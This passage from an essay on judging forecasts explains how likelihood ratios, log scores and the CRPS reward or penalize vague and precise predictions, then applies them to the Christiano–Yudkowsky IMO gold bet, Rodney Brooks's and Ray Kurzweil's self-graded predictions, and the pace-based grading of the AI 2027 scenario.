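The narrow range has a normalized error of (159 − 145)/10 = 1.4, and the wide one (159 − 175)/250 = −0.06, so the wide range is much more accurate by this measure. The model also has a term for informativeness, which gets worse as the range gets wider, and for most participants this outweighed the difference in accuracy. But participants may instead have ignored the ranges and compared the midpoints. They would still have chosen the narrow range, because its midpoint was 14 countries from the truth and the wide range's was 16.

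Yaniv and Foster attribute the preference to the norms of conversation, which require people to be informative as well as truthful. They add that forecasters are rewarded sooner for being informative than for being accurate, because listeners can see at once whether a forecast is informative but have to wait to find out whether it's accurate.

The same pressure affects people who make estimates. In the 1997 studies, three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose among units such as decades and centuries, as if answering a friend. The second gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth. The third gave a best guess, plus or minus an error. The three groups' ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Asking for 95% certainty did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other two methods.

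To reach 95%, the typical person in the second group would have needed to make every range 17 times wider. An estimate of 200–260 million for the US population would then run from below zero to 740 million. Students who heard about such corrections often objected that the estimates would be worthless. The original ranges did contain useful information, because wider ranges tended to have larger errors, and the typical error was about equal to the width of the range.

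People sometimes accept a lower expected payoff to be specific. Yaniv and Foster cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people read a description of someone and often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broader one that contained it, such as the natural sciences. They did so even in a study where the broader answer had the higher expected payoff.

Listeners' preferences can change once they know the outcome. In another experiment by Teigen and colleagues, two geologists predicted how far lava would flow, one saying 25–35 km and the other 5–55 km. Before the eruption, 88% of participants thought the first geologist sounded more certain, and 87% thought he used more advanced models. Those who then learned that the lava had flowed 45 km rated the narrow forecast 3.2 out of 7 for correctness and the wide one 5.3.

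Participants also penalized narrow ranges when forecasters did not claim high confidence in them. One geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would reach 4–7 km, and another gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2–9 km. Both could have had the same beliefs, and a 50% range should miss half the time. Yet when the flood's reach fell outside the first range but inside the second, participants rated the first forecast 3.2 and the second 6.1 on average.

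These results are consistent with the UN experiment. Participants there chose which estimate was better, and the wide range was almost useless because it was 25 times the width of the narrow one. Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each forecast was, and their wide ranges were still informative. A forecaster who wants approval both before and after the event therefore has a reason to sound specific while remaining vague. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that high-status pundits have learned to do this by describing a vivid scenario without giving a date, conditions or probability for it.

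### The case for staying imprecise

Forecasters can have an honest reason to be vague, because some outcomes depend on decisions not yet made. Kent gives the example of a foreign airfield whose runways could easily be lengthened. The country's leaders may not have decided whether to do so, in which case an analyst has no decision to discover. Technology forecasters face this problem too, since a breakthrough can depend on projects that nobody has yet started or funded.

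Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) explain why it is hard to answer well when you know little about a subject. People who know enough can find a range that is wide enough to be confident in and narrow enough to be useful, but for people who know too little, no such range exists. Participants in this position often gave an informative answer that they weren't confident in, although they could make the range as wide as they liked. Many preferred to say "don't know" when they had that option. A forecaster who gives a very wide range, or declines to give one, may be holding back the kind of informative but doubtful answer that most people would give.

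False precision can also mislead the people who use a forecast. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal probabilities by saying that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated the tables from the text.

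Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities contain information. They took 888,328 forecasts on 380 geopolitical questions, rounded them to coarser scales and scored them again. With two levels, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above it became 75%. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average Brier score for all forecasters and for superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier rounds.

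| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (likely or unlikely) | 31% | 562% |
| Three levels (low, medium, high) | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal levels | 2% | 40% |
| Seven levels from official US guidelines | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. For most people, seven levels were almost as good as exact percentages. This suggests that most of the damage comes from words without fixed meanings, and that words would do little harm if each had one, as Kent wanted.

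The worry about false precision has some support at low probabilities, which matter most for breaks. When forecasters gave an event a chance of 14% or less, rounding their answers to about 7% slightly improved the Brier score on the median question, so their distinctions between, say, 2% and 10% often added little. The same rounding made superforecasters' median score 32% worse, which suggests that their finer distinctions were useful. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study can't show how well anyone makes such distinctions several years ahead.

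The defence of imprecision justifies a wide range better than it justifies "could". Someone who gives a 90% chance that a breakthrough will come between 2027 and 2060 admits to knowing little, but readers can still score the forecast. (Comparing it with a narrower one requires the probability that each forecaster gave to the actual date.)

### What common questions and fixed criteria cost

Forecasting tournaments remove most of these advantages. Friedman and colleagues used data from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. IARPA gave participants a common list of questions, so they couldn't fill their records with claims they had chosen themselves. They had to give numerical probabilities, and the questions were precise enough for judges to record the outcomes, which kept forecasters from reinterpreting their predictions afterwards.

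Requiring a minimum number of forecasts can still leave some self-selection. Friedman and colleagues included anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a year, so two participants could have answered different questions.

Precise criteria can miss the event that people cared about. If a question about Olympiad gold had required an AI system to compete as an official contestant, the answer in 2025 would have been "no", since the contest is for school pupils. A looser question might have counted a system that spent weeks on problems that contestants must solve in nine hours. Judges could settle the question under either rule, but neither rule would quite measure whether AI had become as good at these problems as the best pupils.

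Tetlock's 2016 slides show the difficulty with a broader question, whether AI would drive a "4th industrial revolution". He suggested breaking it into smaller ones that judges could settle:

- whether the program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016
- whether driverless Uber cars would operate in Las Vegas in 2017
- whether IBM's Watson would match the best medical diagnostician in 2017
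- whether half of accounting jobs would be automated by 2020
- whether the robotics industry would exceed $155 billion in 2020

A group of questions like this is harder to game than the original phrase and depends less on any single criterion. But none of the five questions is about software that writes text and code, which is how AI later reached most of its users. Someone who foresaw that in 2016 would have earned no credit for it on this list, while someone who expected little from AI could have gained a point by correctly predicting that half of accounting jobs would not be automated by 2020.

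## Comparing forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened

When two forecasters have given probabilities for the same question, a reader can compare how much probability each gave to what happened.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave. Suppose again that most experts give a breakthrough 2% and a lone forecaster gives it 40%. If it happens, the ratio is 40/2 = 20 in the lone forecaster's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 98/60, or about 1.6, in the experts' favour.

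The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the lead in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. The lone forecaster gains 4.32 bits if the breakthrough comes and loses 0.71 if it doesn't. These figures are differences between log scores, so a reader can add them over many questions.

The ratio also shows how far to shift trust from one forecaster to the other. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

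Suppose a reader puts a weight of 95% on the experts' probabilities being right and 5% on the lone forecaster's, which is odds of 19 to 1 in the experts' favour. The reader's forecast is the weighted average, 3.9%. If the breakthrough happens, the odds become 20 to 19 in the lone forecaster's favour, a weight of 51%. If the experts and the lone forecaster then give the same probabilities as before for a similar breakthrough, the reader's forecast for it is 21.5%. If the first breakthrough had not happened, the lone forecaster's weight would have fallen from 5% to 3.1%.

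Such a large change of mind after one event follows from assuming that one of the two sets of probabilities is right and that the reader had no other doubts about either. These assumptions are rarely true of real forecasters.

### Does the ratio reward imprecision?

The likelihood ratio does not favour forecasters for being vague, as an example with dates shows. Vagueness does keep a forecaster from doing very badly, because someone who spreads probability over many outcomes always gives some of it to what happens.

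Suppose a break will come in one of the next 30 years. A uniform forecast gives each year a probability of 1/30, or 3.3%. Two other forecasters pick the same three-year window, one giving it 50% and the other 95%, and each spreads the rest evenly over the remaining 27 years. The table compares them with the uniform forecast.

| Probability on the window | Each year inside | Each year outside | Hit | Miss | Break-even chance of a hit |
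|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 1.85% | +2.32 bits | −0.85 bits | 27% |
| 95% | 31.7% | 0.19% | +3.25 bits | −4.17 bits | 56% |

For the 50% forecast, a hit gives a ratio of 16.7/3.3 = 5, which is 2.32 bits. A miss gives 1.85/3.3 = 0.56, which is −0.85 bits. If the true chance of a hit is *q*, the forecaster breaks even with the uniform forecast when

*q* × gain = (1 − *q*) × loss, so *q* = loss / (gain + loss)

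This is 0.85/3.17, or about 27%, for the 50% forecast and 4.17/7.42, or about 56%, for the 95% forecast.

If the window contains the break on 40% of such questions, the forecaster who says 50% is somewhat overconfident but still gains an average of 0.42 bits per question. The one who says 95% loses an average of 1.20 bits. Their windows are equally precise and equally often right, so the whole difference in score comes from the second forecaster's greater overconfidence.

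The forecaster who says 50% still does worse than the uniform forecast on six questions out of ten, so a reader who counted wins would prefer the uniform forecast, even though it contains no information about the date. The specific forecast has the better total in bits, however, because it gains more on its hits than it loses on its misses.

A correct forecast scores lower when its window is wider. Suppose two people are each 80% sure of their window, one of three years and the other of 15, and the break falls inside both. Both would score the same if we only counted hits, but the narrow window scores 3 bits more than the uniform forecast and the wide one only 0.68 bits more. The wide window also has to be right more often to match the uniform forecast on average, 66% of the time compared with 42% for the narrow one, because a 15-year window would contain the date half the time by luck.

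A vague forecaster can look better than a precise one if a reader divides probabilities for different claims. Suppose one person had given 99% to "AI improves at mathematics" and another had given 10% to "AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025". Both claims came true, so dividing 99 by 10 makes the vague forecaster look far ahead. But the result isn't a likelihood ratio, because the probabilities are for different events. To be compared, both people have to say how likely they think gold by 2025 is, and someone who says only that it "could" happen hasn't given a probability.

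A uniform forecast is also right for somebody who knows nothing about the date. If they picked one window and claimed to be 50% sure of it, they would expect a worse score, because the window has only a 10% chance of containing the date.

### Credit for near misses

In the date example, the log score treats every miss alike. The forecaster who put 95% on the window loses 4.17 bits to the uniform forecast whether the break comes one year after the window or sixteen years after it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the distance into account. For a forecast in whole years it is

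CRPS = sum over years *t* of (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))²

where *F*(*t*) is the stated probability that the break comes by the end of year *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 1 if it has come by then and 0 if it hasn't. For quantities that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Lower is better.

Each term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will the break come by the end of year *t*?" The CRPS is the sum of 30 of these scores, and it is strictly proper for the same reason that the Brier score is. For a forecaster who is certain of a single year, the CRPS equals the number of years they are off by, so a miss of two years scores 2.

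Suppose the window covers years 10 to 12. The table gives the CRPS for a break in the middle of the window, a break one year after it and a break near the end of the period.

| Forecast | Break in year 11 | Break in year 13 | Break in year 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.17 | 2.71 | 7.71 |
| 50% on years 10–12 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 10.96 |
| 95% on years 10–12 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 15.92 |

If the break comes in year 13, both specific forecasts score worse than the uniform one under the log score but better under the other rule. If it comes in year 28, both score worse than the uniform one under both rules, and the confident forecast does so by a much larger margin.

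The CRPS is useful for preparing for the break, because a forecast that is wrong by a year is nearly as good for planning as one that is right. It is less useful for deciding which forecaster to trust, because its scores don't translate into odds between forecasters. The log score penalizes the forecast here so heavily partly because the forecast's probabilities drop sharply outside the window. Few people who are 95% sure of years 10 to 12 really think that year 13 is about 170 times less likely than year 12. If their probabilities fell off gradually on either side of the window, a near miss would get a better log score too.

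### Forecasts that seem too early

Many people who forecast a break look wrong for years before it comes. Suppose Clara thinks a break has a 10% chance of coming in any year if it hasn't already come, and David thinks the chance is 2%. The break comes in year 8.

In each year without a break, Clara gave 90% to what happened and David gave 98%, so she loses log₂(0.98/0.90), or about 0.12 bits, relative to him. After seven such years she is 0.86 bits behind, and a reader who began with equal trust in both would now give her a weight of 36%. The break came in year 8. Clara had given it 10% and David 2%, so she gains log₂(5), or about 2.32 bits, on him. She finishes 1.46 bits ahead, and the reader's weight on her rises to 73%.

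Clara was behind David at the end of each of the first seven years, so anyone comparing them then would have preferred David. That would have been correct on the evidence so far, but the evidence was weak, because seven quiet years are fairly likely under either forecast (48% under hers and 87% under his). Counting correct calls would never separate them, since both were right seven times and wrong once.

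Clara ends up ahead if the break comes by year 19 and behind if it comes later. After 30 years with no break, she would trail by 3.7 bits, a factor of about 13. Under this method, then, a forecaster of breaks can't put off judgment forever by saying that the event is still to come.

Clara gave a 48% chance that the break would take more than seven years, so what investors sometimes say, that being early is the same as being wrong, does not apply to her. It applies better to Ella, who gave an 80% chance that the break would come in the first five years and spread the other 20% evenly over the next 25, which left only 0.8% for year 8. David gave that year 1.7%, which puts him 1.12 bits ahead of her, even though he thought the break would probably take more than 30 years.

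But if the question had been whether the break would come within ten years, Ella would lead David by 2.20 bits, because she gave that 84% and he gave it 18%. Asking for the exact year then lowers her score by 3.32 bits relative to his, which leaves her 1.12 bits behind. She was badly overconfident about which half of the decade the break would come in. She thought that a break in the first ten years had only about a 1% chance of coming in year 8, while David's figure was 9.5%.

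Ella does much better than David on the CRPS, scoring 2.97 to his 11.11 over the 30 years, because for most of the yearly deadlines after year 8, he still thought the break probably wouldn't have come by then. So whether her early forecast was worse than his late one depends on whether the reader cares about the exact year or about how far off each forecast was.

Forecasters who keep moving their date can still score well, though people often mock them as evasive. Suppose Ella had started afresh every January, always giving 80% to the next five years and so 16% to the coming one. Scored year by year, she would have finished 1.44 bits ahead of David, almost the same lead as Clara's. She would have lost ground to David in each quiet year, but gained more than that when the break came, because she had given it 16% and David had given it 2%.

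### The bet on Olympiad gold

The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2021, while arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, they were looking for something about the near future on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky complained about sceptics who keep saying that some achievement won't come in the next five or ten years. He said they are often right for a while because the event can arrive in only one year.

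Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky gave it "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky stated no probability for that.

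Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16/8 = 2, and Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit. If none did, it would be 92/84, or about 1.1, and Christiano would gain 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. Yudkowsky would break even on average if the true chance was 0.13/1.13, or about 11.6%.

Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.05 bits if 16% was right, and Christiano only 0.04 bits if 8% was right. At Yudkowsky's rate, it would take an average of about 67 independent bets of this kind to reach odds of ten to one. Christiano wrote that such updates were "slow going" and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

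Yudkowsky may have lost some credit by saying "at least" 16%, if his real estimate was well above that. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if there was a gold medal. He suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher probability in advance, so that Christiano would also gain more if there wasn't one. One commenter put the chance at 30%. Scored against Christiano's 8%, that forecast would have gained 1.91 bits with a gold medal and lost 0.39 bits without one.

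Christiano later explained his forecast on the page for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market about the bet. His snap judgment had been that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, and he first gave it less than 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. Had he stayed at 4%, he would have lost 2 bits on the medal instead of 1. The change came only from learning more about the contest, since he had seen no new progress in AI that week.

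### How the parties settled it

The terms left room for argument. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's final wording required an AI built before the contest, which took place in July. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed criteria on Manifold, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) described as thorough. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold. His other conditions included these:

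- The system had to finish each day's three problems within 4.5 hours.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but partial credit didn't count.
- A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.
- Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

He added that he would probably have given 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned 0.68 bits against that 10%, instead of 1, so allowing a few more months would have reduced his credit by about a third.

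In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental models had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the result as unexpected, and commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) noted that the market had dropped from about 85% to about 40% during the year. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, which Christiano's criteria allowed. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market then settled as "yes" with his confirmation, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

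*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) nevertheless calls the outcome "not super clear cut", since Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. His forecast deserves some credit for that, but not much. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving that problem. On that question alone, he would have scored only 0.19 bits more than someone who said 16%, because a forecaster gains little from an outcome that a rival also thought likely, and the two would have given failure 96% and 84%.

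Luck also affected the medal, because the gold cutoff and the difficulty of the problems vary from year to year. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the others. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the third problem had been harder, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit.

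Christiano had allowed for lucky years in his 8%. He wrote on Manifold that his main worry was a traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year with a low cutoff. The cutoff turned out to be high, and the winners were general language models. The likelihood ratio depends only on the stated probabilities, so the reasons behind them don't affect it.

### Was one bit too much?

Christiano originally wrote that people who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if none did. A commenter objected that this was far too strong because neither man had put much effort into the question, and would have used factors of about 1.05 and 1.005.

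Christiano replied that his numbers followed from treating the two men as competing experts and averaging their forecasts, but he agreed that the numbers were unreasonable as advice. People already had other evidence about both men, and that evidence wasn't independent of this bet. The bet also compared what each had concluded after a few hours of thought, while observers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the passage to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

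Both sets of numbers can be correct, because they measure different things. A factor of two is right for someone deciding between 8% and 16% as the chance of this particular event. Someone deciding whose general view of AI is better needs the chance of a gold medal under each view, and a hurried guess is a poor estimate of those chances. The commenter's factors fit someone who puts the chance at about 9.5% if Yudkowsky's view is better and about 9% if Christiano's is. On those figures, the medal provides about 0.07 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

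The medal could still matter a lot for beliefs about AI itself. Christiano wrote in advance that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, also a factor of two. The medal could reasonably give him a full bit of evidence about the future of AI while giving other people much less evidence about whether to trust him or Yudkowsky.

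The result also depends on the opponent. Against the commenter who said 30%, Yudkowsky would have lost 0.91 bits on the same medal. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more contrarian position.

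## Public scorecards of cautious and bold technology forecasters

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave a probability for the same event, but most people who make public predictions about technology don't give probabilities. A few of them write down dated claims and later grade them, so readers can see how accurate a cautious or bold forecaster has been over several years.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

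Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, is the best-documented cautious forecaster. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and planned to keep track of them until 2050. The dates take three forms:

- "No earlier than" a year means that the event will not happen before that year.
- "By" a year means that it will have happened by then.
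- "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, when Brooks would be 95.

Some events have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date, which together form a window.

Brooks set his dates according to how far each technology had already come. He expected a technology that nobody had shown working in a laboratory to be a very long way off, and one that existed only as prototypes to be a long way off. Only a technology that was already in wide use and needed mostly gradual improvement might arrive soon. He added that adoption is slower than even this method suggests. For example, the method would have led him to expect IPv6, a newer internet addressing system, to be universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of most kinds of traffic.

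A "no earlier than" date is easy to satisfy because only an early arrival can refute it. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. The 2018 tables contain 53 dates, of which 36 are "no earlier than" and six are "not in my lifetime". Someone who thought that none of these 42 events would ever happen would have agreed with all 42 predictions. Only the other 11 dates required something to change by a deadline.

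The bounds were still informative, because many people expected the events much sooner. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars, mostly from industry executives, that were in circulation in 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none had come true.

The credit a correct bound deserves depends on the rival forecast. Brooks gave no probability for "no earlier than 2028", but if he meant a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and 2028 begins without the event, he scores log₂(90/20), or 2.17 bits, more than an executive who gave an earlier arrival 80%. He scores 0.12 bits less than a sceptic who gave it 2%.

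One of the clearest successes is Brooks's forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. He remembers people taking offence at his pessimism. Battery-electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025, and only 10.5% even in the record third quarter, when buyers were hurrying to use a tax credit before it ended. Brooks grades his own forecasts, but that hardly matters here because anyone can check this one against sales figures.

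### How Brooks keeps score

Brooks colour-codes each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Under the rules in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), a "no earlier than" date counts as accurate if the event has not happened by the time that year arrives. He said he might later add another colour for events that still had not happened years afterwards. That would be useful, because a "no earlier than" date can be correct and still suggest that an event is much closer than it is.

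He sums up the results in words, not as a percentage. In January 2026 he wrote that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". One forecast was clearly too pessimistic. It said that venture capitalists would not see the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, before 2021. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, admits the error and says he wrote the forecast out of frustration.

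In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) stopped using his long tables of predictions and ruled on seven more predictions before their dates arrived, three of them almost 18 months early. That left 19 open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". Six of the seven were "no earlier than" dates that he declared safe, such as 2028 for a robot that can help elderly people wash and get out of bed. The seventh was a forecast that private companies would be flying customers to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He counts it as correct in his introduction to the spaceflight section, but concedes a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic.

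Grading forecasts before their deadlines favours cautious ones. A grader can decide in July that an event won't happen by the end of next year, but will rarely feel sure enough to decide that it will. This probably did little harm here, since electric cars were never going to triple their share in a few months, but it would be riskier in a faster-moving field.

A scorecard also leaves out anything the forecaster didn't make a prediction about. The Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his predictions, and eight years later the total was 582. He says he did not foresee this growth, but it doesn't count against him because he made no forecast about it. He also almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the market. This was good judgement, but it also kept a likely miss off his scorecard.

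### Did driverless taxis arrive eight years early?

Two of Brooks's grades depend heavily on what his words meant. One is for his prediction that before 2032, no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within even a limited area.

By the end of 2024 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was running a service in San Francisco that Brooks (2025) said "looks and feels like" the predicted event. He introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking the forecast as simply wrong. The category covers things that look like the predicted event but are not what everyone was expecting.

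Brooks's main objection is that people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to go round a truck that isn't going to move, though they don't steer, and he cites reports that they step in every one to two miles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some of them stopped and sent staff requests for confirmation. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

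Brooks set this requirement before Waymo succeeded. He wrote in January 2019 that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". It's less clear whether this rules out remote staff who only give advice. In his 2021 scorecard he was stricter, and asked whether a remote person could even set a waypoint for a stuck car. His original post also says the milestones are about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations, which may help his case more. Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, but that doesn't show whether the service can pay for itself.

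On a plain reading, the forecast was wrong by about eight years. People in San Francisco can order a car with nobody in the driver's seat, choose where to go and pay for the ride. The remaining doubt is whether the pickup and drop-off points count as "arbitrary". Brooks took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. Most people who read the 2018 table would probably still say the predicted service exists.

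Brooks has also been more generous to Waymo where this was unlikely to hurt his score. He had forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote helpers towards the 50. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have needed to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. If he had made the same concession for the 2032 forecast, he would have had to mark it as a miss.

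His rivals' grades also depend on whether remote help disqualifies Waymo. If it does, Brooks is still right and the executives of 2017 were all wrong. If it doesn't, an executive who had promised this kind of service for 2020 was about four years too early, while Brooks was at least eight years too late.

(One date has changed between versions of the tables. The first driverless taxi service with fixed stops was due no earlier than 2022 in the original post and in the 2019 and 2021 scorecards, but no earlier than 2021 in those from 2025 onwards. Brooks's grade is the same either way, because he says that no service was truly driverless by then.)

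### Are language models "beyond deep learning"?

The other disputed grade is for Brooks's prediction that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that somebody would already be working on it and that there were already papers about it. He now gives himself credit for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date, and ChatGPT was already well known in December 2022.

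However, language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network, with many more layers. If "beyond deep learning" means a different technique, the forecast has not yet come true, and its deadline is the end of 2027.

The comments under the original post give Brooks's reading some support. A reader called Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks replied that he hadn't meant it would. He expected the hype to move on to a new "poster child" for AI, which applicants to graduate school would mention more often than deep learning. Language models fit this description well, so he can reasonably claim to have got the timing right.

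He readily says he had no idea what the next big thing would be. In his January 2021 scorecard, he saw no real candidates for it, compared GPT-3, an early large language model, to a Ouija board, and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Many other inventions would also have satisfied his forecast. Somebody who believed it in 2018 would have known roughly when to expect a change but not what to study or invest in.

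Another grade looks too generous. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start to run stories that the era of deep learning was over. He counted this as correct partly because of an article in *The Economist*, which reported in its headline that an understanding of AI's limitations was "starting to sink in". That is a weaker claim than that the era of deep learning was over.

Brooks's newer predictions will be harder to grade. In 2025 he made five about the ten years to 2036, and most don't include a number or a specific event. One says that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". Brooks notes that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic.

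### Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is an older example of a bold forecaster whose scores depend on who grades the predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions, most of them for 2009, and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a total of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions in one of Kurzweil's books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and they judged a much smaller share to be correct. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half to be false.

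The two sets of grades don't cover exactly the same list, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how generously Kurzweil graded himself. The volunteers' grades for the two dates are easier to compare, and they suggest that his predictions were less accurate 20 years ahead than ten.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made a bold forecast that is still unresolved. For more than a decade he has given about a 50% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, by 2028. Against a sceptic who gave the same event 5%, Legg would score 3.32 bits higher if AGI arrives in time and 0.93 bits lower if it doesn't. They would first have to agree on whether a particular system was AGI, which could be harder than deciding what counts as a driverless taxi.

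### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

*AI 2027* grades its scenario by pace, the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. If growth predicted to take 12 months takes 16, the pace is 12/16, or 75%.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, this period would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore estimate that it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

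Grading each prediction as right or wrong gives a different impression. The table shows three of the predictions for 2025.

| Prediction | What happened | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Wrong |
| The leading AI company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion | Right, if the figure was a minimum |
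| AI companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October | Wrong |

The valuation came only four months late, but it counts as wrong, just as the test score does. If everything had happened at either 95% or 5% of the predicted pace, every prediction with a deadline would have been wrong. Measuring the pace distinguishes a forecaster who expected progress slightly too soon from one who was completely mistaken.

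A no-change forecast amounts to predicting a pace of zero, so the measured pace of 65% is closer to the scenario's 100% than to no change. A forecast that extended the existing trend would be harder to beat, since AI was already improving quickly when the scenario came out.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got about 65% by averaging over categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which they consider less important than what AI can do.

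Errors in the original forecast can also distort its score. The scenario's graph of time horizons contained a mistake. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model.

AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, also came to think that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, when the scenario began. It now thought AI had only reached the estimated level by the end of the year. The group therefore said that the grade was "arguably" too harsh, because there had been real progress during 2025, but from a lower starting point.

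In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the method, and used 75% as its main figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up since February, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had been much too optimistic. It also split the estimate of AI's effect on research into two.

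Some of the scenario's predictions can't be graded on pace because they describe things that either happen or don't. *AI 2027* predicted that China would be merging its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which Lifland and Kokotajlo say does not seem to have happened. It also predicted that the leading company would be able to keep out top criminal hackers, and they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached this level. But they thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They also admit that some of the statements about 2025 were already true when they published them.

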